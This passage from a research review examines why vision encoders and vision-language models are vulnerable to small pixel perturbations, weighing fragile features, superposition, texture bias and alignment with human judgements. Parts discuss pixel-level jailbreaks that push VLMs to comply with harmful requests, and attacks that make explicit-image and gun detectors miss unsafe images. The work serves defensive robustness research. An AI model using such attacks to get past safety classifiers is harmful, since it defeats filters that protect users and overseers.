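Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts on a small network with enough room to represent all its classes at right angles. In networks without enough room, 98% of attacks transferred when the training data forced the features into nearly the same arrangement, compared with 5% when the arrangements varied freely.

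They then trained image classifiers that use self-attention, as LLaVA's CLIP encoder does, and narrowed the layer before the output. When ten classes shared two dimensions, the overlap between classes correlated strongly (0.89) with how a perturbation affected the classes it wasn't aimed at. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. Superposition is thus enough to cause vulnerability, but these results don't show that it is the main cause in ordinary classifiers, and Stevinson and colleagues don't claim that it is.

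The two theories may be partly compatible. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new classifier can learn from mislabelled images because the perturbations combine many useful features that interfere with each other. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training drops the features that perturbations easily flip, because keeping them hurts performance, and that the remaining features then overlap less.

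If fragile patterns are the problem, an encoder that used only the features people use would be much safer. But if superposition is the problem, that encoder could still be fragile, because the directions for features such as ears, tails and fur overlap. Organising the embedding by meaning, as fine-tuning on human judgements does, might not reduce the overlap, since classes with similar meanings, such as cat and dog, tended to share directions in Stevinson and colleagues' classifiers.

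Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation. They estimated how many independent directions images can vary in while a network still confidently assigns them to the same class. For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, the number was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of one class vary in only about 10 to 20. If a class fills nearly the whole space of images, every picture is close to it, so a small perturbation can move a picture into that class. Across 18 classifiers, the more robust ones had lower numbers, but even the best were around 250.

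The correlation with robustness is useful evidence, but the comparison with people is less useful. Salvatore and colleagues compare all the images the network classifies as cats with photographs of cats, rather than with all the images a person would call cats. People still see a cat after a slight change to any pixel, so the images they call "cat" also vary in every direction.

### What an encoder would give up

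If fragile patterns are useful, an encoder that ignores them should be less accurate on ordinary images. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this may be why people do worse than networks on some benchmarks. A lower score on ordinary images could therefore mean that an encoder has become more human-like. Hardened encoders make VLMs somewhat less accurate, but this alone doesn't show that the loss comes from ignoring useful patterns.

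Making a classifier more robust doesn't always make it less accurate. Ilyas and colleagues describe a variant of their mathematical model in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training still produces a fragile one. Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training can raise accuracy when there is little training data.

Adversarial training can lower a model's overall accuracy and still make some images easier to classify. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared a standard ResNet50 with a robust one, adversarially trained on perturbations of length 1. Accuracy on 50,000 ImageNet photographs was 76.2% for the standard model and 70.4% for the robust one. The robust model got 5,002 photographs wrong that the standard one got right, but it got 2,140 right that the standard one got wrong.

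Zhang and colleagues attribute those 2,140 errors to fragile patterns that mislead the standard classifier on unaltered photographs. When they removed fine detail from the images, the standard classifier got up to 31.8% of them right. But any two classifiers disagree about some borderline images, and a small change can alter how those are classified. Trimming 2% from the edges of the photographs removed about a third of the images from this group and brought in others, which is also consistent with borderline cases. Fragile patterns probably mislead the standard classifier on less than 4.3% of the photographs.

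### Does the theory apply to jailbreaks?

None of these experiments tested a model's refusals, so whether the theory extends to VLMs depends on whether its definitions apply to them. The definitions require a label. CLIP has no fixed classes, but captions can serve as labels, so a pattern is useful if it helps match a photograph with its caption. Nothing in CLIP's training discourages useful but fragile patterns, so the theory could well explain why a small perturbation makes a VLM misread a picture.

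The label $y$ can also be a human judgement, such as which of two images people find more similar to a reference. Fine-tuning an encoder on these judgements rewards any pattern that predicts them on ordinary images, whether or not people use that pattern. The encoder could then agree with people by relying on patterns that an attacker can reverse. This may have happened with DreamSim, whose agreement with people almost disappeared under attack. To rule out such patterns, training would also have to teach the encoder that small perturbations don't change people's judgements, which is roughly what adversarial training does.

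Jailbreaks fit the theory less well, because the attacker is after compliance and not a wrong description. Let $s$ be the log-probability of complying with a harmful request minus that of refusing. The effect of each pixel on $s$ is

$$\nabla_x s = J_\phi(x)^\top\, \nabla_\phi s$$

where $J_\phi(x)$ describes how the embedding responds to the pixels, and $\nabla_\phi s$ describes how compliance responds to the embedding. The theory helps to explain why the embedding responds so strongly to patterns that people ignore. It does not explain why a change in the embedding should make the language model comply.

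For the theory to explain jailbreaks as well, some fragile pattern in ordinary images would have to predict whether the right response is to comply or refuse. This is possible if safety training pairs harmful pictures with refusals, since an attacker could then remove whatever pattern marks a picture as harmful. But in a typical pixel-level jailbreak, the photograph is harmless and the harmful part is in the text. A model like LLaVA-1.5 learned to refuse from text, so no pattern in the photograph was ever evidence for refusing.

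It seems more likely that the perturbation pushes the embedding into a region that ordinary photographs don't reach, where the refusal training no longer works. Salvatore and colleagues show that CLIP has regions that ordinary photographs don't reach. Starting from random noise, they optimised images until the similarity between image and caption reached 0.6, about twice what real photographs usually get. The results still looked like noise to people, and the method worked as well with a caption of random letters as with "a photo of a bedroom". But they didn't limit the size of the perturbation, so the experiment doesn't show how far a perturbation of 4/255 can move the embedding of a real photograph.

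An encoder that didn't respond to any small perturbation would protect the VLM whatever the attacker's goal, but one that ignored only the useful fragile patterns would offer less protection. It might block many transfer attacks, which seem to depend on patterns that models share, but a white-box attacker could still look for bugs specific to it. Jailbreak images transferred unevenly between models in Weng and colleagues' tests, which suggests that such perturbations often depend on details of the model they were made on.

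## Does texture bias explain the weakness?

Texture may be one of the fragile patterns that networks use and people ignore. Textures such as fur, feathers and elephant skin consist of fine detail, which small pixel changes might disturb while leaving an object's outline intact. If attacks work this way, an encoder that relied on outlines, as people do, should be harder to fool.

Researchers have good evidence that robust networks rely more on shape, but much less evidence that getting a network to rely on shape makes it robust.

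### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested ten people and four image classifiers on pictures whose shape and texture conflict. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to combine photographs of objects with textures from 16 categories such as cat, elephant, clock and bottle. All four classifiers had recognised every original photograph and texture. The people saw each combined image for a fraction of a second, then clicked on a category.

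The measure counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

$$\text{shape share} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

People's shape share was 95.9%, while the classifiers' ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. Another group of people was told to ignore shape and click on the texture, but still had a substantial shape bias.

The classifiers may rely on texture partly because classifying ImageNet photographs hardly requires outlines. A network that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels, with no information about how they fit together, had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

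Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting so that texture would not help identify the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised images had a shape share of 81%. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was only 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the standard version, but training on both kinds of image raised it to 74.6%.

The network trained on stylised images also did better than the standard network on images with random noise, low contrast and several other distortions, though it wasn't trained on any of them. It did worse on blurred images. On ImageNet-C, a set of 15 common corruptions such as snow, motion blur and JPEG compression, the standard network had an error score of 76.7, where lower is better. The network trained on both stylised and ordinary images scored 69.3, but the one trained only on stylised images scored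 77.3, so its shape share of 81% brought no overall benefit there.

None of these tests used worst-case perturbations. They showed improved robustness only to distortions chosen without regard to the network. As with the mouse-guided classifier, that is weak evidence of robustness to attacks.

### Where the bias comes from

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) traced much of the bias to how developers prepare training images. Standard training crops photographs at random, sometimes keeping as little as 8% of the image. A crop that small may show plenty of a cat's fur but rarely the whole cat. When Hermann and colleagues cropped from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape share rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. With larger random crops, colour changes, blur, noise and longer training, the share reached 62.2% without any stylised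 images. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

Architecture mattered less. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, had the highest Brain-Score of the three such networks tested, but its shape share was only 20.3%. A network can therefore do well in comparisons with brain recordings and still rely mostly on texture.

Texture-biased networks also contain a lot of information about shape. Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the shape category of cue-conflict images from one of ResNet-50's last layers. It was right 66.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. In AlexNet, an older network, shape was easier to read than texture. So the bias depends partly on how the final layers use information from earlier layers. This matters for VLMs because the language model receives the encoder's patch vectors, not a classifier's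 final decision.

Newer models are closer to people on many of these tests. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of unusual images, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. The best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets, though people saw each image for only 200 milliseconds. Larger training sets made the biggest difference. CLIP came close to people overall, but a considerable gap remained in error consistency, which measures whether people and models fail on the same images.

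*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the original finding. In the cue-conflict images, the texture covers the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence from the whole image gets more evidence for texture than for shape. The textures also include colours and pieces of outline. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

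Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces. To reduce texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges. The table gives accuracy relative to accuracy on the original photographs.

| | Shuffled 3 × 3 grid | Shuffled 6 × 6 grid | Smoothed texture | No colour |
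|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The fine shuffling hurt the accuracy of the basic ResNet-50 far more than the smoothing did, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts. But the shuffling also creates false edges, which may cause errors for other reasons. And smoothing reduced the basic network's accuracy by about a fifth but people's by only 2%, so the network seems to depend on texture more than people do.

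Part of the disagreement is over what counts as texture. Some of the textures in the 2018 experiment were crowds of objects, such as many bottles side by side, and Burgert and colleagues would say that these contain local shape. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that recognises things from small details and makes little use of how those details fit together. Better training reduces this tendency a lot, and CLIP, the encoder that matters most for VLMs, hardly differs from people on this test.

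### Robust networks go by shape

Adversarial training reliably increases the use of shape. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compared standard and adversarially trained versions of three classifiers on the cue-conflict images. The average shape share was 25% for the standard versions and 67% for the adversarially trained ones. In the 2021 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues, which included five versions of ResNet-50, the shape share rose with each increase in the strength of adversarial training.

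The same five networks handled random degradations worse as the adversarial training got stronger. Rotating a picture by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%. Chen and colleagues likewise found no general improvement on ImageNet-C, where only the robust AlexNet beat its standard version. If a preference for shape protected networks from distortions, we would expect the opposite.

The link probably arises because adversarial training penalises a network for using any detail that a small perturbation can change. High-contrast outlines survive perturbation better than faint surface patterns do, so the network comes to depend on them. Chen and colleagues found some direct signs of this in AlexNet. The robust network's filters were much smoother than the standard network's (a measure of roughness fell from 110 to 64), and the robust network's first layer blocked most of the pixel noise that the standard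 one let through. But the same measure rose slightly in ResNet-50, from 18.4 to 20.0, so smoother filters can't be the whole explanation.

They also looked for units that specialise in shape and found few. Individual units in the robust networks tended to detect simple things like colours and textures, even though the networks' answers favoured shape.

If robustness produces shape bias in this way, the two will be correlated across any collection of models that includes adversarially trained ones. This may be partly why Hoak and colleagues found that cue-conflict scores were among the best predictors of robustness.

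### More shape without more robustness

A simple model shows why shape bias need not bring robustness with it. Suppose a classifier chooses between "cat" and "elephant" by the sign of a score,

$$g(x) = w_s\, s(x) + w_t\, t(x)$$

where $s(x)$ is the evidence from the outline, $t(x)$ is the evidence from the texture, and positive values favour "cat". For a cat with elephant skin, $s$ is positive and $t$ is negative, so the classifier answers "cat" if $w_s s$ is larger than $w_t |t|$. Reducing $w_t$ to zero gives a shape share of 100%.

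Now an attacker changes each pixel of an ordinary cat photograph by up to ε. For small changes, this can lower $s(x)$ by about $\varepsilon \|\nabla s(x)\|_1$, the sum of the effects of all the pixels. The answer becomes "elephant" when

$$\varepsilon\, \|\nabla s(x)\|_1 > s(x)$$

The weight $w_s$ cancels out, so whether the attack works depends on how the network calculates its evidence about outlines, which the cue-conflict test doesn't measure. If the network adds up thousands of faint cues, it may be as fragile as the classifier that averaged 10,000 weak features.

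Figures from Zhang and Zhu's *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) suggest that, in practice, a network can have one of the two properties without the other. They trained versions of ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet and tested them on images with altered textures. They also tested a deliberately undertrained network to check that lower accuracy on ordinary images did not explain the results. The stylised column counts only images whose originals the network had classified correctly.

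| Training | Ordinary images | Stylised images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.0% | 7.3% | 0.01% |
| Standard, undertrained | 60.1% | 7.2% | 0.01% |
| Adversarial, up to 1/255 | 69.4% | 18.3% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial, up to 4/255 | 61.9% | 20.5% | 6.9% |
| Adversarial, up to 8/255 | 54.4% | 18.8% | 14.3% |
| Adversarial, up to 4/255, one-step attacks | 63.4% | 20.2% | 0.1% |

Zhang and Zhu think the higher accuracy on stylised images partly explains why adversarial training works. But the weakest adversarial training produced nearly all of that gain, and the network still failed almost completely under attack. Training on one-step attacks, which are quick and crude, had the same result. On Caltech-256, another collection of photographs, training with a budget of 8/255 instead of 1/255 raised accuracy under attack from 1.7% to 31.2%, while accuracy on stylised images fell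 from 22.1% to 19.8%.

Accuracy on stylised images measures only indirectly how much a network relies on shape, and the weakly trained networks may resist perturbations smaller than those in the test. Still, something other than reliance on shape must explain the difference between 0.2% and 14.3%.

Shape bias may not even explain the gains against ordinary distortions. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021), Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues trained networks on edge maps (drawings of an image's contours). This raised shape bias but did not consistently help with distorted images. Training on stylised images did help, but they suggest this may be because it made the training images more varied, with the higher shape bias a largely unrelated by-product. They did not study attacks.

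CLIP is the clearest counterexample. In Burgert and colleagues' test, it relied on shape, texture and colour to almost the same degree as people did. Yet LLaVA-1.5, which uses another version of CLIP, answered no questions about photographs correctly after perturbations of 4/255. An encoder can apparently rely on these cues about as much as people do and still have almost no adversarial robustness.

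### Coarse and fine detail

Some researchers have looked for the explanation in the scale of detail that a network uses, which they describe in terms of spatial frequency. Stripes that repeat 28 times across an image have a frequency of 28 cycles per image. The outlines of large, smooth objects are mostly low-frequency, and fine texture is high-frequency.

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured which frequencies people and networks need. They added noise to faint grey photographs, one frequency band at a time, and found how much noise reduced accuracy to 50%. People were sensitive to noise mainly in a narrow band of one octave (a doubling of frequency), from about 28 to 56 cycles per image. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, each of those cycles spans four to eight pixels.

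The 76 networks tested recognized objects using bands of spatial frequencies two to four times as wide as the band people use. Noise at frequencies that people don't use could therefore disrupt a network without bothering a person, which sounds much like an adversarial perturbation. The width, position and peak sensitivity of a network's band accounted for 51% of the variation in shape bias. Among adversarially trained networks, they accounted for 66% of the variation in robustness.

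Surprisingly, though, adversarial training made the bands even wider, and so less like the human band. Subramanian and colleagues suggested that networks with narrower bands might be more robust, but they didn't test this by narrowing a network's band.

Shao, Ren and colleagues have since tried something close to this in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026). They used classifiers trained in earlier research to match activity in different areas of the human visual cortex, and estimated each classifier's reliance on a frequency band from how much of an attack's perturbation fell in that band. Classifiers that relied more on the human band were more robust (rank correlation 0.98). The correlation was 0.87 for reliance on frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image.

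Shao and colleagues then directly changed which frequencies the networks relied on, by replacing 30% or 50% of the training images with versions scrambled outside a chosen frequency band. Steering networks towards the human band did not make them more robust, and sometimes made them less so. Steering them towards low frequencies helped only modestly, even though it shifted their reliance much further than matching them to the brain had. Shao and colleagues conclude that the change in frequencies is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations, not the main reason for the extra robustness.

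So a correlation of 0.98 did not predict what happened when researchers intervened. The correlations between shape bias and robustness are weaker and warrant at least as much caution.

### Shape, texture and printed words in VLMs

In a VLM, the encoder and the language model both affect whether an answer relies on shape or texture. Burgert and colleagues cite *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2025), by Gavrikov, Lukasik and others, as evidence that VLMs use shape in a more human-like way. The title suggests that the wording of the prompt may matter too. Suppose a VLM answers "cat" when asked about the outline of the cat with elephant skin, and "elephant" when asked about its surface. The embedding must then contain both cues, and the question determines which one the language model uses.

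A developer could raise a VLM's shape share in this way without changing the encoder. An image would still have the same embedding, and a perturbation could move that embedding just as far. So a VLM's shape share is an even poorer guide to its encoder's robustness than a classifier's is.

In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models and concluded that CLIP's encoder relies too much on "local textures". That would support the texture explanation, but their main example is printed text. When a photograph of an object also contained a misleading word, maps of the image regions that most influenced CLIP shifted from the object to the word. Some of CLIP's internal components also responded disproportionately to text.

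Printed words are small shapes with a meaning, so they are not texture in the sense used by the cue-conflict test. People read them too, and developers would not want to remove that ability from a VLM's encoder. The audit included no pixel-level attacks, so its findings apply mainly to jailbreaks that use visible content.

The audit does add to the evidence that adversarial training and human-like vision are different things. Jia and colleagues found that adversarially trained versions of CLIP were less accurate than ordinary CLIP on two sets of natural photographs. These versions correctly classified 31.6% of the first set, which shows objects with misleading labels attached, and 34.2% of the second, which consists of unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong. People recognise about 90% of the second set. SigLIP 2, a newer encoder without adversarial training, did better than the adversarially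 trained versions on nearly every test.

Texture bias therefore looks more like a symptom of the weakness than its cause. A network that relies on fragile detail will often prefer texture, and adversarial training reduces both the reliance and the preference. Reducing texture bias in other ways leaves much of the fragility, though the modest gains from low-frequency training suggest that fine detail plays some part. Texture bias is even less connected to pixel-level jailbreaks, which don't require the model to misclassify an image.

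## Do human-aligned encoders resist perturbations better?

Researchers can also train an encoder directly on people's judgements about pictures, then attack it to see whether agreeing more with people makes it more robust. In the best experiment of this kind, the training made a CLIP encoder agree with people much more often but left it just as easy to attack. Training the same encoder to withstand attacks made it more robust and also brought it closer to people's judgements.

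### Human judgements and hardening, separately and together

Croce and colleagues ran the experiment and also measured how badly attacks affect DreamSim. They used NIGHTS, a dataset of computer-generated images in which people chose which of two images looked more like a reference image. The images differ in features such as pose, viewpoint, colour, object shape and the number of items. The attacker changes the reference image by up to 4/255 to make the encoder pick the image that people did not.

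Their main encoder was a convolutional version of CLIP, which they hardened in two ways, both using ImageNet photographs and perturbations of up to 4/255. One was FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues used for VLMs. It keeps the embedding of each perturbed image close to the original CLIP's embedding of the unaltered image.

The other method, TeCoA, uses class labels. CLIP has a text encoder $\psi$ that places captions in the same space as images. Let $t_k$ be a caption for class $k$, such as "A photo of a dog", and let $f_k(x)$ be the cosine of the angle between the image's embedding $\phi(x)$ and the caption's embedding $\psi(t_k)$. TeCoA trains the image encoder to minimise

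$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\log \frac{e^{f_y(x+\delta)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x+\delta)}}$$

where $y$ is the correct class. The fraction acts as the probability of the correct caption, so the encoder learns to match each image to its caption even under the worst perturbation. TeCoA lets the embedding move as long as the class stays recognisable, whereas FARE holds it near its old position. Neither method uses human judgements of similarity.

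Croce and colleagues then fine-tuned the original and hardened encoders, without attacks, on human choices from NIGHTS. The table shows how often each version agreed with people on choices held out from training.

| CLIP encoder | Agreement on unaltered images | Agreement under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Original, tuned on human choices | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| Hardened with FARE | 90.6% | 74.3% |
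| Hardened with FARE, then tuned on human choices | 95.3% | 85.6% |
| Hardened with TeCoA | 92.3% | 81.9% |
| Hardened with TeCoA, then tuned on human choices | 95.0% | 87.2% |

Tuning the original encoder on human choices raised its agreement with people by 8.2 percentage points, but the attacker could still reverse essentially every correct choice. Hardening the encoder with FARE raised agreement by 3.4 points, and hardening it with TeCoA raised agreement by 5.1 points.

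Hardening also improved agreement for three other CLIP encoders and for two versions of DINO, an encoder trained on images without captions. The older DINO's agreement rose only from 90.2% to 90.9%, though its accuracy under attack rose from 1.1% to 72.2%.

TeCoA's gain in agreement might come partly from extra training on labelled photographs, but FARE's gain must come from training on perturbations. Without perturbations, FARE would compare the encoder with an identical copy of itself, so the loss would start at zero and the encoder would not change.

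The hardened encoders' scores under attack also seem reliable. When Croce and colleagues increased the attack on the FARE encoder from 100 steps to 1,000, agreement stayed at 74.3%. An attack that only queries the model, without calculating each pixel's effect, caused no further failures. The TeCoA encoder kept 78.5% agreement under perturbations of length 3, a kind it wasn't trained on. A perturbation of that length would change each pixel value by about two levels if it were spread evenly over the image.

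However, choosing between two images is an easy test. On ImageNet, where the encoder must pick one of 1,000 classes, perturbations of 4/255 cut the TeCoA encoder's accuracy from 67.1% to 35.3% and the FARE encoder's from 62.6% to 23.4%. With so many classes, a wrong one is often close by, so a smaller shift in the embedding is enough to cause an error. A language model can also give many different answers to the same image, so the two-alternative scores probably overstate how safe these encoders would be in a VLM.

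### What human tuning adds to a hardened encoder

Tuning on human choices made the hardened encoders more robust on NIGHTS, even though the tuning included no attacks. Some of the gain came from the encoders making more correct choices before any attack. But the share of correct choices that stayed correct under attack also rose, from 82% to 90% for the FARE encoder and from 89% to 92% for the TeCoA encoder.

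Croce and colleagues suggest that NIGHTS requires only a few features, which adversarial training has already made robust, and that tuning on human judgements then reduces the weight of the remaining fragile features. If so, this tuning can add to robustness once adversarial training has provided most of it.

The benefit did not carry over reliably to other tasks, though. In one, the encoders detected photographs of guns by comparing each new image with 1,000 labelled examples. The attacker changed the gun photographs by up to 8/255 to make them look safe. The FARE encoder flagged 92.4% of them before tuning on human choices and 68.4% after. For the TeCoA encoder, the figure fell from 87.4% to 70.0%.

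On the pornography detector described earlier, human tuning raised the FARE encoder's detection rate under attack from 75.0% to 78.8% but lowered the TeCoA encoder's from 70.4% to 65.6%. The tuned FARE encoder was worse at recognising harmless images as safe, with its rate falling from 88.6% to 78.4%. Croce and colleagues think that tuning on NIGHTS may make encoders too specialised in judging which of two images is more similar to a third.

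The gun test also provides the best evidence in this study that human tuning might help an unhardened encoder. The original CLIP flagged 9.9% of the altered gun photographs, and the tuned version flagged 20.4%. But the tuned version also labeled more harmless images as guns, and accuracy on unaltered safe images fell from 83.6% to 75.7%. Part of the gain may therefore reflect a greater tendency to label any image as a gun.

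Developers can also run adversarial training on human judgements. R-LPIPS, an earlier similarity measure, was trained this way on a different set of human choices. In Croce and colleagues' tests, it agreed with people on 71.6% of unaltered NIGHTS trials and 16.2% under attack. That is far below the hardened CLIP encoders, but R-LPIPS uses AlexNet, a much older network, so the result is weak evidence about the method.

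Another experiment shows how much the attacker's knowledge matters. The maintainers of LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned images, detected explicit pictures with a small classifier on top of a CLIP encoder. The detector flagged 99.6% of unaltered unsafe images. It flagged 28.2% when Croce and colleagues attacked the encoder without using the classifier, and none when they attacked both together.

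A detector based on the FARE encoder flagged 82.8% of images under the weaker attack. Rejecting an image if either detector flags it raised this to 91.0%, but also rejected more harmless images. However, the drop from 28.2% to zero shows that an attack on an encoder alone can understate what an attacker could do with the whole system. Encoder tests used to predict a VLM's safety can understate the risk in the same way.

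### Which human judgements improve

Hardening does not make an encoder agree more with people on every measure. On the odd-one-out task from THINGS, where the ceiling is about 67%, the original CLIP agreed with people 50.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% for the hardened FARE encoder and 48.1% for the hardened TeCoA encoder. DreamSim scored 47.5%, despite its very high agreement with people on NIGHTS.

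The results were different on BAPPS, a set of human choices about small image patches that have been blurred, recoloured or otherwise distorted. Either hardening method raised CLIP's agreement with these choices from 68.2% to about 74%, while tuning on human choices from NIGHTS raised it to only 71.2%.

Croce and colleagues suggest that hardening makes an encoder rely more on features connected with meaning. The THINGS results don't fit this well, since picking the odd one out of three objects depends heavily on what the objects are. It seems more likely that hardening teaches the encoder just one fact about human vision, that faint pixel changes leave a picture looking the same. That would help most with matching people's judgments of how alike two images look.

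Another experiment tested which images an encoder gives nearly identical embeddings. Croce and colleagues started with an almost uniform grey image and adjusted it until its embedding matched that of a photograph. With the original CLIP, the two embeddings reached a similarity of 0.99, but the image still looked like noise. With the hardened encoders, the image had roughly the same objects, colours and layout as the photograph.

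DINO, which was not used to make these images, gave similar results. Its similarity scores between the photographs and the reconstructions were 0.07 for the original CLIP, 0.43 for FARE and 0.49 for TeCoA. So hardening made CLIP more human-like in a way that tests based on judgements about ordinary pictures would miss, because they don't measure whether the encoder confuses a photograph with noise.

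### Teaching an encoder which things belong together

DreamSim and the tuned CLIP encoders learned mainly from judgements about how images look. AligNet, a fine-tuning method from Muttenthaler and colleagues, concentrates on meaning. It starts from 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by about 12,000 people. These choices cover only 1,854 images, and fine-tuning encoders on them directly usually made the encoders worse at recognising new kinds of object from one example.

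They therefore trained a "teacher" first. They took a large SigLIP encoder, left it unchanged, and learned a linear map from its embedding $\phi(x)$ to a new one:

$$z(x) = W\phi(x) + b$$

They chose $W$ and $b$ so that similarities between the new embeddings would predict people's choices, including how divided people were. The map raised the teacher's agreement with people on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%.

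Next, they used the teacher's embeddings to sort ImageNet photographs into clusters. They drew ten million sets of three photographs, each with two from one cluster and one from another. For each set, the teacher gave a probability $p$ that each of the three possible pairs was the most similar. They then trained other encoders, the "students", to give probabilities $q$ close to the teacher's, by minimising the average of

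$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} p \log \frac{p}{q}$$

A further penalty kept the students' weights near their starting values.

The teacher is a clear example of how human alignment can rise without any change in how an encoder processes pixels. When an attacker perturbs an image, the teacher's new embedding shifts by

$$z(x+\delta) - z(x) = W\big[\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\big]$$

The expression in brackets is the original encoder's shift, which is unchanged. $W$ could happen to shrink the directions an attacker uses, but its training doesn't encourage this because it includes no perturbed images. The teacher's agreement with people still rose by more than 17 percentage points.

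The whole network can change in the student models, but the reorganisation by meaning is stronger in the later layers. When Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the first five layers on BAPPS, agreement with human judgements changed by less than two percentage points on every type of distortion. The early layers may therefore respond to a perturbation much as they did before.

AligNet improved accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers often get wrong and people find easier. The average gain was 5.6 percentage points, and the largest was 9.5. Results on artificially corrupted images were mixed, and SigLIP became slightly worse. Neither the paper nor its supplement tests AligNet against optimised perturbations.

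Accuracy on the ImageNet-A photographs, sometimes called "natural adversarial examples", is a poor guide to adversarial robustness. In the AligNet supplement's comparison of networks of the same design, an ordinary network classified 11.3% of the photographs correctly, one tuned with AligNet 15.2%, and an adversarially trained one only 8.8%. Jia and colleagues also found that adversarially trained versions of CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP on such photographs. If training against optimised perturbations can lower the score, we can learn little from AligNet's gain about how the encoder would do under attack.

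It is also uncertain how much of AligNet's general improvement comes from human judgements. As a control, Muttenthaler and colleagues trained students on a version of the SigLIP teacher that had not been trained on those judgements. These students agreed with people much less on THINGS but kept most of the improvement in learning a class from one example, which suggests that learning from a strong teacher can help even if the teacher is not human-aligned.

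### Human alignment and robustness across hundreds of models

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) compared 491 existing image classifiers with more than 425,000 human similarity judgements. They expected models that agreed with these judgements very closely or very little to learn new classes from a few examples better than models in between.

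The prediction comes from information theory. Imagine a teacher who describes a new object by answering questions such as "Is it more like a cat than a dog?" If the student's own view of similarity differs from the teacher's on a fraction $e$ of such questions, each answer carries at most

$$C(e) = 1 + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits of useful information. With 5% disagreement, that is about 0.71 bits, and with 25% it is 0.19. At 50% an answer is worthless, because the student may as well toss a coin. Beyond that, the answers become useful again, since a student who knows that most of them are reversed can reverse them back.

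Sucholutsky and Griffiths found signs of a U-shape in learning from few examples, and a similar pattern on ImageNet-A. On one measure of alignment, the five most human-aligned models classified 59.9% of the ImageNet-A photographs correctly, the five closest to average alignment 10.3%, and the five least aligned 30.9%. So high alignment went with good performance, but some models with low alignment also did fairly well.

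They argue that the theory also predicts robustness to adversarial examples, because choosing one means searching for the image on which a model and a person disagree most. But $e$ is the rate of disagreement on randomly drawn questions, and attackers choose theirs deliberately. DreamSim, for example, rarely disagrees with people on ordinary trials but nearly always does under attack.

They tested adversarial robustness only on ImageNet-A, a set of naturally difficult photographs, so their conclusion that human alignment brings "lower susceptibility to adversarial attacks" is not based on tests with images deliberately altered to fool the model.

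Hoak and colleagues did attack their models. They started with 197 models from Brain-Score and kept 118 after removing those that would not load, did not suit ImageNet or would not run under AutoAttack. They averaged each model's scores within each of the three classes of benchmark and compared those averages with the model's accuracy under perturbations of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255.

| Class of benchmark | Most variation in robustness explained | Budgets with a statistically significant relationship |
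|---|---|---|
| Neural | 13% | All three |
| Behavioural | 7.1% | 0.25/255 only |
| Engineering | 27% | 0.25/255 and 0.5/255 |

Even the best of these explains little more than a quarter of the variation. The engineering benchmarks measure general competence as well as resemblance to people.

Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better than the averages did. The best included the cue-conflict tests, which give higher scores to models that go by shape rather than texture, and two tests of how well a model predicts neurons' responses to texture images in V1 and in V2, the next area of the visual cortex. The neural tests don't measure a preference for either shape or texture, so Hoak and colleagues' conclusion that the strongest predictors assess a preference for texture over shape is misleadingly worded.

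More surprisingly, the behavioural benchmarks often correlated negatively with robustness at the two larger budgets. This complicates the case for human-aligned encoders, because these benchmarks compare models' behaviour with people's. Adversarial training may be one reason. Geirhos and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks perform worse on randomly degraded images, and some behavioural benchmarks use degraded images, so this training could raise robustness while lowering behavioural scores.

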